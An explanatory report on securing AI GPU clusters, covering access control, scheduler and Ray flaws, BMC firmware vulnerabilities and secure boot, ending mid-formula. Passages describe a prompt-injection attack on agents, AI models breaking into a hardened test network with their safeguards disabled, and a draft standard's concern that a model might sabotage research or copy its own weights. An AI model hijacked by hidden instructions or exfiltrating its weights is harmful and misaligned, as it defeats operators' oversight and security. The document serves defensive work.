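# Established security practices in AI computing infrastructure: access control, encryption, resource limits and redundancy for GPU clusters

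## What a GPU cluster is and what established security practice assumes

A GPU cluster is a group of servers that work together as one computer to train or run artificial intelligence (AI) models. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers first built them to draw images, but they suit the arithmetic of AI models just as well. A large cluster has tens of thousands of GPUs, and the largest have more than 100,000. A cluster also includes the networks, storage, power supply and cooling that the chips need.

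Operators protect these clusters mostly with measures that engineers developed for office networks, web servers and scientific supercomputers. Security specialists call these measures controls. A control is a technical or organizational step to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a password, a firewall, disk encryption or a spare power supply. Each control depends on assumptions about the system it protects and the people who might attack it, and some of those assumptions don't hold for GPU clusters.

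### One training job, from login to checkpoint

To train a language model, a researcher first connects to a login node, a server at the edge of the cluster that checks who she is and what she may do. She then submits a job, specifying the program, the data and the number of chips, to a scheduler, which queues jobs from many users and assigns each one to free machines. Many training clusters use Slurm, a scheduler widely used on scientific supercomputers. Operators are also turning to Kubernetes, which manages software in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run.

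When a user's turn comes, the scheduler starts their program on a set of nodes. A node is a server with one or more ordinary processors (CPUs) and several accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most accelerators are GPUs, though Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do similar work. Each accelerator has its own very fast memory, which holds some or all of the model's weights during training. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

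Training proceeds in steps. In the simplest arrangement, every accelerator processes a different batch of data and calculates how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. The accelerators then combine their results, apply the same average change, and begin the next step. None can continue until the exchange is complete, so a slow connection anywhere delays the whole job. The accelerators therefore have their own high-speed network, called the fabric. It may use Nvidia's NVLink inside a server or rack and a technology such as InfiniBand between racks. Training produces short, intense bursts of east-west traffic, which is data moving between machines inside a data center. To save time, machines on the fabric often read and write one another's memory without involving the operating system, a technique called remote direct memory access (RDMA).

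The training data comes from the cluster's storage. Raw text, images and video often sit in object storage, which keeps each item under its own identifier and supports little beyond storing and retrieving whole items. A parallel file system spreads files over many servers so that large numbers of nodes can read them at once. The job also periodically saves a checkpoint to storage. A checkpoint is a copy of the model and its training state from which an interrupted run can resume. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes hardware failures that occur daily and sometimes hourly at the largest sites, where one failed node can halt a run of several weeks. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights, the most valuable data in the building, so a long run can leave many copies of them in storage.

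Our researcher's job also depends on two systems she never touches. The first is a separate management network, which administrators use to install software and monitor the machines. It connects to the management processor, a small computer inside each server that works even when the server's main system is off. The second is operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers in the power and cooling equipment. An attacker who shuts down the cooling stops the training run without logging in to the cluster.

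### NIST's four zones

A GPU cluster most closely resembles a scientific supercomputer, which specialists call a high-performance computing (HPC) system. Security staff have learned that they cannot simply copy office controls onto these machines. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that designers build supercomputers for maximum performance, with hardware, software and working habits unlike those of ordinary IT. It divides such a machine into four zones by function. Guo and Tomlinson, in a NIST draft of July 2026, apply the same four zones to AI data centers and describe what changes.

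| Zone | What it does | What differs in an AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Checks users and administrators; connects the cluster to outside networks | A gateway also receives requests to trained models from outside users and applications |
| Management | Configures the machines, runs the scheduler, keeps logs | Heavier monitoring, which covers requests to models as well as the machines |
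| Computing | Runs jobs on nodes that share a fast network | Many more accelerators per server, of several kinds; less precise arithmetic for speed; constant exchange between accelerators |
| Data storage | Holds data and results | Object storage for raw material; frequent checkpoints; regular exchange with outside sources |

From a security standpoint, the access zone changes most. A supercomputer's access zone deals mainly with account holders, while that of a company selling AI services must also accept requests from strangers and pass them to the accelerators. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that it faces greater threats as a result. They leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate effort, so the four zones do not describe a whole facility.

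GPU clusters inherit some weaknesses from supercomputers. On most scientific machines, Guo and colleagues explain, the storage system relies on the operating system of each connected node to enforce file permissions. This works only if every connected node is trustworthy, because a rogue machine that connects gains complete control of all the data in the file system, whatever the permissions on individual files. The arrangement is reasonable when one institution runs every node for its own staff, but much less so when several tenants (customers or teams) share a cluster.

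### What an attacker may want

A model's weights are the obvious target for a thief. RAND (2024), a US research organization, focused its study of AI security on them because they are the product of everything a developer has spent on computing, data and research. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only modest computing power to run the stolen model. The thief must also know the model's structure, but may be able to work it out from the weights. The defender's one natural advantage is the size of the weights. Those of a leading model fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and produces traffic that someone can notice.

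Algorithms, the methods a developer uses to make its models better or cheaper, lack that protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that some of the most important ideas in the field are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Such ideas can also be worth more than the weights of any one model, because a thief with the computing power and staff to use them can improve every model it goes on to build. Controls on a cluster can protect the code and configuration files there, but much of this knowledge is in documents, chat messages and people's heads.

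Training data is expensive to collect and may include legally protected medical or personal records. Computing time also costs money, and an intruder can run their own jobs at the owner's expense or send requests that need so much computation that paying users get no service.

Other attackers may want to do damage rather than steal. They can add corrupt examples to the training data or interfere with the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers used a method called Rowhammer to change values in GPU memory, which badly reduced a model's accuracy. An operator who finds a damaged model may not be able to tell an attack from a defect, because faulty chips also produce wrong results without warning.

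### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

How much protection these assets need depends on who might attack them. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. For each class, it defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop most such operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the full definitions. The sample measures below come from RAND's study of model weights.

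| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Level | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centers |
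| OC3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 | Software interfaces that make weights hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
| OC4: standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | Hardware limits on the rate of outgoing data; four independent layers |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in production use; eight independent layers |

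Insiders are unusual members of OC3 because a disgruntled researcher has far less than $1 million but already has a login. RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because a robust defense against either costs about the same.

The levels are cumulative, and the claims made for them weaken toward the top. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" the operations in its class, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The scale is based on the judgment of about 30 experts, not on measured results, and they agreed far more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL1 and SL2 are therefore fairly firm descriptions of good practice, while SL4 and SL5 are closer to informed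 proposals.

### How to test an established control

In security, "legacy" can describe a practice that has proved itself over many years and remains in use, such as giving each user only the access the job requires. It can also describe something outdated that nobody has replaced, such as a server that no longer receives updates. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports advice that touches on both meanings. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organizations to disconnect legacy systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and added that the tools and standards for good protection already exist. An established control is legacy in the first sense, though its age alone doesn't show whether it is good.

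A security control carries over to a GPU cluster unchanged if the cluster satisfies all of the control's assumptions. If the cluster breaks some of them but engineers can compensate, the control needs adapting. If the cluster breaks an assumption on which the whole method depends, the control fails there, and the operator needs another way to reach the same goal.

A perimeter firewall, for example, sits where an organization's network meets the outside world, examines passing traffic and blocks whatever breaks its rules. It protects the organization if attackers come from outside, their traffic has to pass through the firewall, the firewall can keep up with the volume, and harmful traffic looks different from permitted traffic.

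All four conditions usually hold for the researcher's login. Her connection comes from outside, carries little data and passes through a single checkpoint, much as it would in an office, so a firewall works here too.

Requests to a trained model are harder to screen. In a distillation attack, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train a cheaper imitation. Each question may be legitimate, so a rule about addresses and protocols will not catch the attack. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that operators log the questions together with the answers and look for suspicious patterns. The checks still happen at the same point in the network, but they must also cover the content of the exchanges. Bulk data transfers strain the firewall through their volume, so operators route them through dedicated transfer nodes with their own monitoring. Some high-security sites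 also cap the transfer rate.

A perimeter firewall does not protect the fabric, because traffic between accelerators never reaches the perimeter. An intruder who already controls one node can therefore attack its neighbors without passing the firewall. Moving the firewall inside would not help much, since it would have to inspect enormous bursts of data while every accelerator in the job waited. Guo and Tomlinson also find firewalls often inadequate against insiders, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers. They favor "zero trust", an approach in which the system checks every user, device and request wherever it comes from.

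### A cheaper and more skilled attacker

Controls also rest on assumptions about attackers, including that operations needing more expertise take more people and money. RAND's classes reflect this assumption. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results that weaken it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the defenses included separate account systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the company, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software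 on the machines. These are established controls, and AISI planted no weaknesses for the models to find. Each model started with a network connection but no login, and had to take over the research network by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI found that no model had completed its earlier, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

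The test favored the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with cyberattacks. No people defended the network, and only automated software responded to alarms. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest updates. A router configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. However, Haigh noted that it may be better defended than many live networks, and AISI regards the results as a minimum of what the models can do.

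Zero Energy contained no accelerators, scheduler or fabric, so the result does not measure how well a GPU cluster would withstand an attack. It applies most directly to the office and research networks around a cluster, where the people who run the cluster keep their accounts. The attack cost $168 and took less than a day, which is easily within the budget of OC1, the amateur level on RAND's scale. But the models did original security research and built their own tools, which is far beyond what RAND expects of an amateur.

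An actual amateur would still need a way in and a model without safeguards. Such models may not stay scarce for long. Anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its restrictions, and AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautioned that this gap can't be used to predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

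Controls that depend on the attacker running out of time or expertise lose the most effectiveness. One is slow patching, which relies on attackers needing days or weeks to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack. Haigh now advises organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. A cluster in the middle of a weeks-long training run has no quiet period for updates, as an office does overnight, and stopping any node to update it may stop the run.

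## Access control for users, software and AI agents

Access control determines who can reach a piece of software, which matters a lot when an operator can't quickly patch a flaw in it. It includes the login prompt at the edge of the cluster, the rule that stops one team from reading another's files, and the checks that programs make on one another.

### Four steps and three principles

Suppose a researcher starts a job that reads a checkpoint. She first gives her username to claim an identity, which is called identification. She then proves the claim with a secret key on her laptop and a code from her phone. This is multifactor authentication because it combines two kinds of proof. Authorization, which determines what she may do, usually happens more than once. The scheduler checks whether her project may use the nodes she wants, and the storage system checks whether her account may read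 that checkpoint. The machines record her actions throughout so that someone can audit them later.

Each step can fail while the others work. If a thief has the researcher's key and phone, the thief passes authentication and every later step treats the thief as the researcher. If an administrator accidentally makes the checkpoint readable to everyone, authorization fails even though every user logged in as themselves.

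Least privilege means giving each person and program only the rights their task requires. Someone who evaluates a finished model needs to read its checkpoint but not overwrite it. Zero trust is based on the assumption that breaches will happen, as Guo and Tomlinson explain, so access is checked repeatedly, including inside the cluster. Dual authorization requires two people to approve an action before the system carries it out.

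### SSH keys and login nodes

Researchers commonly log in with SSH (Secure Shell), a method of controlling a remote machine over an encrypted connection. The user creates two matching keys, puts the public one on the cluster and keeps the private one on her own computer. The cluster admits anyone who can prove possession of the private key. This defeats password guessing, but an intruder who copies the private key file, along with any passphrase that protects it, can log in until someone removes the public key from the cluster.

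In May 2020, attackers broke into supercomputers across Europe. According to SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack Hits ARCHER Supercomputer in UK* (2020), the operators of ARCHER, the UK's main academic research supercomputer, disabled logins on May 11 after an attack on its login nodes. Jobs already running or queued continued, but users could not submit new ones, and the operators replaced all passwords and SSH keys. In Germany, the Jülich Research Center shut down three systems and the Technical University of Dresden shut down one, as TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* reported. According to an analysis described by WeLiveSecurity (2020), the attackers used compromised SSH credentials to get in and mine the cryptocurrency Monero. The attackers also hit victims in China and North America, and investigators could not confirm how they had obtained the credentials.

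That uncertainty made the cleanup larger. Scientists often have accounts at several centers, so a key stolen from one may give access to another. VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) announced that the Flemish supercomputing centers had found nothing abnormal on their clusters but would still revoke every public key that users had uploaded before that date. According to Davenport's *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, he was still asking on the morning of May 14 whether the University of Bath should cancel every key and password or only those for its Balena cluster. The university decided that everyone who had used Balena during the affected period must change their university password as well.

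A second authentication factor would stop a thief who has only the key file. NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) calls for one at the entrance to a supercomputer and relaxes the rules further in. An overlay adapts a general catalogue of controls to one kind of system, and this one does so for each of a supercomputer's four zones.

| Zone | Who may log in | Repeat checks during a session |
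|---|---|---|
| Access | All authorized users and administrators | Rare, because many sessions run for a long time |
| Management | Administrators only, by a separate approved route | Normal |
| Computing | Administrators, and users on the nodes the scheduler has given them | Rare, because a check could interrupt a job |
| Data storage | Administrators only; users reach their files through the file system | Required for administrators |

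The overlay lets a logged-in user move between nodes under the same identity without a second factor, though a change of identity should require one. It notes that supercomputing sites often set the time until the next identity check "to infinity" and suggests compensating measures such as locking the user's screen. These concessions are sensible for jobs that run for days, but they also let an attacker who takes over an open session, for example through malware on the user's laptop, use her access without a second factor.

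### Slurm and the MUNGE key

After the researcher logs in, the cluster's machines must be able to verify which user sent each request. Most Slurm clusters do this with MUNGE, a small authentication service that runs on every node. When she submits her job, MUNGE on the login node creates a credential, a short message that contains her user ID and is protected with a secret key shared by all the nodes. The scheduler uses its own copy of MUNGE to verify the credential, then accepts the user ID in it. This method is fast and requires no password, but anyone who obtains the shared key can create a valid credential for any user.

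In February 2026 MUNGE's maintainer disclosed a flaw that let an attacker with access to a node extract the key material. The attacker could corrupt MUNGE's memory by sending it a message with an oversized length field (Dunlap, 2026, *CVE-2026-25506*). The flaw affected every version from 0.5 to 0.5.17. Titouan Lazard of the security firm LEXFO found it during an audit, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited it. Wickberg, who directs Slurm's development at Nvidia, told operators to treat it as seriously as a flaw that gives any local user full control of a machine.

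To fix the flaw, operators only had to install MUNGE 0.5.18 and restart it on every node, with no change to Slurm. Replacing a key that someone might already have copied is much harder. Dunlap advised sites to schedule maintenance time for it after patching. Wickberg warned that there is no safe way to change the key while the cluster is running, and recommended that sites keep the existing key if they patched promptly. Slurm's newer built-in authentication did not have the flaw, but operators can't safely switch to it while jobs are running either. Operators in the middle of a long training run therefore have to stop the run or trust that nobody used the flaw before the patch.

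Slurm also has its own privilege levels, and bugs in how it enforces them can be as serious as a stolen key. Wickberg (2025), in *Slurm versions 24.11.5, 24.05.8, and 23.11.11 are now available (CVE-2025-43904)*, announced a fix for a bug that let a Coordinator, who manages one group's account, promote a user to Administrator. According to Wickberg's announcement, releases in September 2026 fixed a similar bug that let an Operator alter Administrator accounts in the accounting database.

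The same releases fixed a flaw in the command that copies a file to all of a job's nodes. Debian's *CVE-2026-65107* describes how a user could alter the list of groups in the request and so write to locations normally closed to them. Each of these attacks starts from a valid account, so login checks alone would not prevent them.

### Kubernetes roles

Kubernetes administrators divide a cluster into namespaces, often one per team, and write roles that list permitted actions, such as starting a container or reading a stored password. They grant these roles to people or to service accounts, which are identities for programs. A program can therefore have its own rights, whereas a Slurm job normally runs with all the rights of the person who submitted it.

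Some sites run both Slurm and Kubernetes. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kubernetes installation on part of Isambard-AI, a national AI supercomputer in Bristol, England. Slurm still schedules the largest jobs there, while Kubernetes is meant for shared AI models and for research on sensitive data such as medical records.

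Kubernetes and a supercomputer establish identity differently, which caused a problem when they were combined. A supercomputer relies on the user number that the operating system attaches to each program, but a program inside a container may be able to change that number, so it no longer reliably identifies the user. Kubernetes' network rules did not help, because they don't apply to RDMA traffic on the fabric. Watson and colleagues adopted a method that ties permission to use the fabric to an identifier that the node assigns from outside the container, where the program can't change it. This required modified drivers and network software.

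### Ray and the ShadowRay campaigns

Ray is open-source software that spreads a Python program over many machines, and AI teams use it to train models and to answer users' requests. Its designers assumed a trusted network, so for years Ray would run any command from anyone who could reach its control page, without a login. The documentation told users to protect the cluster from outside with firewalls and similar barriers.

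Many users did not. Oligo Security, which sells protection against such attacks, reported in March 2024 that intruders had taken over thousands of Ray servers in hundreds of clusters, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The earliest trace dated from September 5, 2023, so the intruders had controlled some machines for about seven months. Most of the clusters were mining cryptocurrency or had a hidden connection through which the intruders could send more commands. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targets.

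The machines also held credentials for other systems. Oligo Security saw evidence that the intruders had stolen hashed passwords, and found that they could also reach private SSH keys, database passwords, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack. Many clusters ran with the highest privileges. In one case, the component that manages Ray on Kubernetes had administrator rights, so anyone who controlled it could also control the roles meant to restrict it. Least privilege would have reduced what the intruders could take, though it would not have kept them out of Ray.

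Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability. It argued that Ray is meant to run other people's code, and that adding authorization would be complex and might break existing programs. This position was consistent with its documentation. But security databases marked the flaw as disputed, and many scanning tools ignore disputed flaws. Some published installation templates also made the control page available on every network connection by default.

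In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count includes decoys that researchers set up to attract attacks, and only some of the exposed servers had intruders. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand active machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Another server gave access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. The intruders also took credentials that gave full control of a database behind a working application.

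Once inside, the attackers spread without exploiting any further flaws. They asked Ray for a list of all active nodes and submitted a job to each, as a legitimate user might. They limited their programs to about 60% of the processors to avoid attention. On one machine, Ray's control page showed no GPU activity while a hidden program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026) found that several criminal groups were exploiting the same weakness by January 2026.

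Ray version 2.52 later added authentication with an access token, a long secret that a program presents instead of a password. GitHub's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025) warned that users had to turn it on themselves. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 enables it by default for single-machine clusters, with some exceptions, and version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters.

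Ray's authentication token blocks access by anyone who doesn't have it, but provides little other protection. Every node and user of a cluster shares the same token, which never expires and which Ray stores in plain text. Because the token doesn't identify individual users, an operator can't revoke one person's access without replacing the token for everyone. Ray 2.55 and later can use Kubernetes roles instead, which allows operators to give users different rights.

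### Is ordinary access control enough?

The measures described so far are familiar from office networks. The argument that they are enough for a GPU cluster depends on three premises:

1. A credential stands for one person.
2. The operator can list in advance the rights each person needs.
3. Misuse shows in the logs.

If all three hold, the system admits the right people, limits them to their work and detects anyone who abuses their position. All three nearly hold in a payroll office, where a clerk does much the same tasks every month and an unusual payment stands out.

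Someone who steals a researcher's key can log in as her, but her permissions limit the damage the thief can do. The logs may also help, for instance by recording a login from an unfamiliar country, but after that the thief's jobs appear under her name among her own.

The 2025 overlay by Guo and colleagues gives logging in the computing zone the lowest priority, because thousands of nodes record the same events and the volume can slow the machine. For AI data centers, Guo and Tomlinson want more logging, done automatically and in real time wherever data is handled, but they say it must not reduce computing speed. More records will not help if nobody reads them. In the ShadowRay campaigns, Ray's own job history recorded the intruders' commands, which Oligo found there later. The intruders also read that history and used its error messages to correct their attacks.

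Broad research permissions create a security problem even when only authorized users hold credentials. Researchers write their own software and change it daily, and according to the overlay, it can be difficult to restrict a supercomputer to a fixed set of functions. A program that loads a checkpoint to test the model needs the same permission as one that loads it to copy the weights, so permissions cannot distinguish legitimate use from theft. The operator can still limit which checkpoints a researcher may read and for how long.

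The overlay's main remedy is to confine users' software to the access and computing zones. This protects the management and storage servers but not the weights, which must be in the computing zone while the job runs. Guo and Tomlinson add that insiders can move data out very quickly, which leaves little time to notice a suspicious log entry.

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running commands and reading files, complicate access control in three ways. If an agent works under a researcher's account, her credential no longer identifies only her, and the log may not show whether she or the agent deleted a file. Nobody knows exactly which steps an agent will take, so the rights it needs are hard to list in advance, and people are tempted to give it all of their own. An attacker can also misuse an agent without stealing a credential, by hiding instructions in a document it will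 read. In this attack, called prompt injection, the resulting commands come from a genuine account on an approved machine.

Guo and Tomlinson now count AI agents as insiders because the agents act autonomously. Like an employee, an agent has legitimate access and can cause harm by intent or by mistake. But some of the usual precautions against insiders, such as background checks and employment contracts, have no equivalent for software.

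In some ways an agent is easier to control than a person. An operator can give each agent its own identity, linked to the person responsible for it, with credentials that expire when the task ends. Kubernetes service accounts provide much of this. On a Slurm cluster, an agent started by a researcher normally has the researcher's user ID and all their permissions, unless the site creates a separate account for it. With separate identities, operators can distinguish an agent's actions from its user's in the logs and give the agent narrower permissions. Operators still can't determine from the identity whether a permitted action serves the task or an attacker's hidden instruction.

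### Requiring a second person

Dual authorization requires two people to approve a command, which guards against stolen credentials and misuse by trusted people. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, includes it. Organizations would choose which commands need two approvals, with emphasis on operations that involve their most sensitive models or the encryption keys that protect them. For any operation on model weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian, someone with the highest of five levels of clearance. The system can enforce the rule by splitting a secret between the two people so that neither can act alone.

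A thief with one researcher's key would then need an accomplice or a second theft. The operator also only has to identify a small number of dangerous actions, rather than predict every right a researcher might need. Guo and Tomlinson apply similar reasoning to mistakes, and recommend that a person give final approval to critical actions, such as putting a new model into public use.

Two people can still conspire, and the NIST catalogue that the draft draws on suggests rotating the duty to make this harder. Carelessness may be the more common problem. An approver who receives dozens of requests a day, each with code that takes an hour to read, will probably stop reading the code. If both people rely on the same AI model to review it, an error in that model can lead both to approve code they should have rejected.

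A second approval therefore works best for rare, easily understood actions, such as exporting a set of weights. It suits everyday research poorly because a researcher may run many small experiments on a model in an afternoon. For that work, Thiergart and colleagues propose weight enclaves, isolated areas that hold the most sensitive models and run only code that has passed testing and carries an approved digital signature. The draft bans interactive coding there, so a researcher could not type a command, see how the model responds and try another.

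This would most hinder work that needs direct access to the weights, including interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers. A change that takes seconds today would first have to be tested and signed. To limit delays, the draft allows faster experimentation in the wider network around the enclaves, which has no connection to the outside world.

Even this might not stop a determined state. The draft requires dual authorization partly because a private company may not be able to vet its staff well enough. For the most sensitive posts, it proposes interviews with candidates and their references, followed by intensive monitoring, but it does not settle whether companies will need help from governments. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse it. It is a proposal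 for 2028 or 2029, so it is not evidence of what either company does today.

Thiergart and colleagues expect AI systems to do much of the research by then. The experiments these systems write would run in closed environments with few privileges, outside the enclaves. A model might also try to sabotage research or copy its own weights elsewhere, which they class as a distinct insider threat. Many defenses against spies would also work against such a model, but this first version of the draft contains no measures designed specifically for it.

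## Access to the hardware: management processors, firmware and physical entry

Permissions and approvals work only if the software that enforces them runs as intended. For example, the operating system blocks a researcher from reading another team's checkpoint. But a lower layer starts the operating system, and whoever controls that layer can bypass the check by changing the operating system as it loads or by starting a different one without the check.

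The programs in this lower layer are called firmware because they are stored in the hardware components. A GPU server has firmware in its motherboard, management processor, network cards, storage controllers and GPUs. Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centers. Altered firmware keeps its high privileges after an administrator reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disk, and many security tools can't detect it because they run in a layer above it.

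### What a management processor can do

Administrators use a server's management processor, or baseboard management controller (BMC), to switch the power on and off, open the console, change boot settings and install firmware. The BMC also reports temperature, power draw and fan speed. InfoQ (2026) notes that these functions let administrators run thousands of machines without visiting them, so an operator can't simply remove the BMC to make a server safer.

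A cluster operator buys thousands of identical servers with the same firmware and connects their BMCs to a shared management network, so an attack that works on one server works on all of them. Restarting even one server can halt a training job. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that a compromise of the management network can spread across a cluster, and recommends giving that network the highest level of protection.

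### The AMI MegaRAC flaw

Many server makers use MegaRAC, BMC software from the firmware company AMI. In March 2025, Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2024-54085. MegaRAC could accept requests without a login if they came from the server it managed, and the flaw let outsiders make their requests appear to come from that server. An attacker could gain full control without a password, then install malicious firmware, damage the motherboard with excess voltage or make the server restart endlessly.

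Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10 if the BMC was reachable from the internet and 9.6 if an attacker had to be on a neighboring network. The company warned that an attacker in one such position might send commands to every other BMC on the same part of the management network and force all the machines to restart continually.

The confirmed products included the HPE Cray XD670, a GPU server, and machines from Asus and ASRock Rack. SecurityWeek also listed Lenovo and reported that AMI's BMC technology was in millions of devices, including some made by Nvidia. About 1,000 potentially vulnerable systems were directly visible on the internet.

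AMI had a fix by March 11, 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), but each server maker then had to add it to its own firmware. HPE published its bulletin on March 20, and TechRadar's *Asus patches security flaw which could have bricked servers* reported that Asus later released updates for four motherboards. Operators also had to take servers out of service to install the update.

Nobody knew of any attacks when Eclypsium disclosed the flaw. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-54085* records that on June 25 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, with a July 16 deadline for fixing it. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The entry doesn't identify any attackers or victims, so it is evidence that someone used the flaw, but not that anyone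 used it against a GPU cluster.

### Supermicro's three rounds of patches

Supermicro, another large server maker, has its BMCs check a digital signature before accepting new firmware. The company signs the firmware with a private key, and the BMC uses the matching public key to confirm that the firmware is genuine and unaltered. Nvidia's security researchers found a way around this check, and Supermicro released a patch in January 2025.

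*Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how the security firm Binarly bypassed the patch and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Binarly then bypassed the next round of patches as well. The underlying mistake was using a list inside the update file to determine which parts the signature covered, so someone who altered the file could also alter what the BMC checked.

In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) concluded that the third round of fixes, released in January 2026, had finally solved the problem. He was still concerned that Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys and that, on one board he examined, the new checks ran in a less protected part of the system than the old ones.

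Supermicro listed more than 100 affected products and knew of no malicious use. It rated the last two flaws 7.2 out of 10, lower than the AMI flaw, because an attacker first needs administrator rights on the BMC. An attacker can get those rights through a weak password or a flaw in the login process. The firmware flaw then lets the attacker keep access even after the password is changed.

In June 2026, Supermicro credited a security team at CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, with finding another flaw that could let an attacker permanently compromise the BMC. Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* lists a further flaw with a severity rating of 8.8. An attacker needs some existing access to exploit either flaw.

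### Exposed controllers and shared code

Many BMCs are easier to attack than these cases suggest. In August 2026, HD Moore, a security researcher and co-founder of runZero, presented 123 flaws in products from eight vendors, most of them unpatched. According to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, the new flaws meant that an attacker could easily enter roughly one in three BMCs on internal networks, up from about 12%. Some affected devices held a million dollars' worth of GPUs and had a web login with no password. The figures for internal networks come from runZero's customers, so they may not represent GPU clusters.

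Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers* describes a 2026 scan that found nearly 37,000 internet-reachable machines using IPMI, an old protocol for remote management. About two-thirds gave out a scrambled form of a password without requiring a login, a problem known since 2013. The researchers could recover more than 30% of those passwords by trying ordinary word lists or predictable factory formats.

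Buying from several manufacturers does not always spread the risk, because their products may share code. Moore found a login flaw in OpenBMC, open-source firmware used in products from Supermicro, Nvidia, Intel and others. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) announced the details in September.

In October, TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reported a flaw, rated 9.5 for severity, in EDK II. Many manufacturers use this open-source code as the basis for their UEFI, the firmware that starts a server and loads its operating system. Researchers at Anthropic and Google had found the flaw and planned to keep it private until January 2027. AMI published a fix early, which gave attackers a chance to study the flaw before most manufacturers had distributed updates. No exploitation was known at the time.

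### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

Engineers protect firmware by having each component check the next one as the server starts. Nothing checks the first component, so it must be one that nobody can change. This small component is called the hardware root of trust, and it contains fixed code or keys that the rest of the system relies on.

In secure boot, each program verifies the next program's digital signature before running it. If the signature is invalid, the server stops or switches to a recovery copy. The check happens on the machine itself, and a remote customer cannot see the result.

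Measured boot keeps a record of what started. Each program computes a hash of the next one, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program changes. It sends the hash to a protected chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which updates a stored value:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next program)

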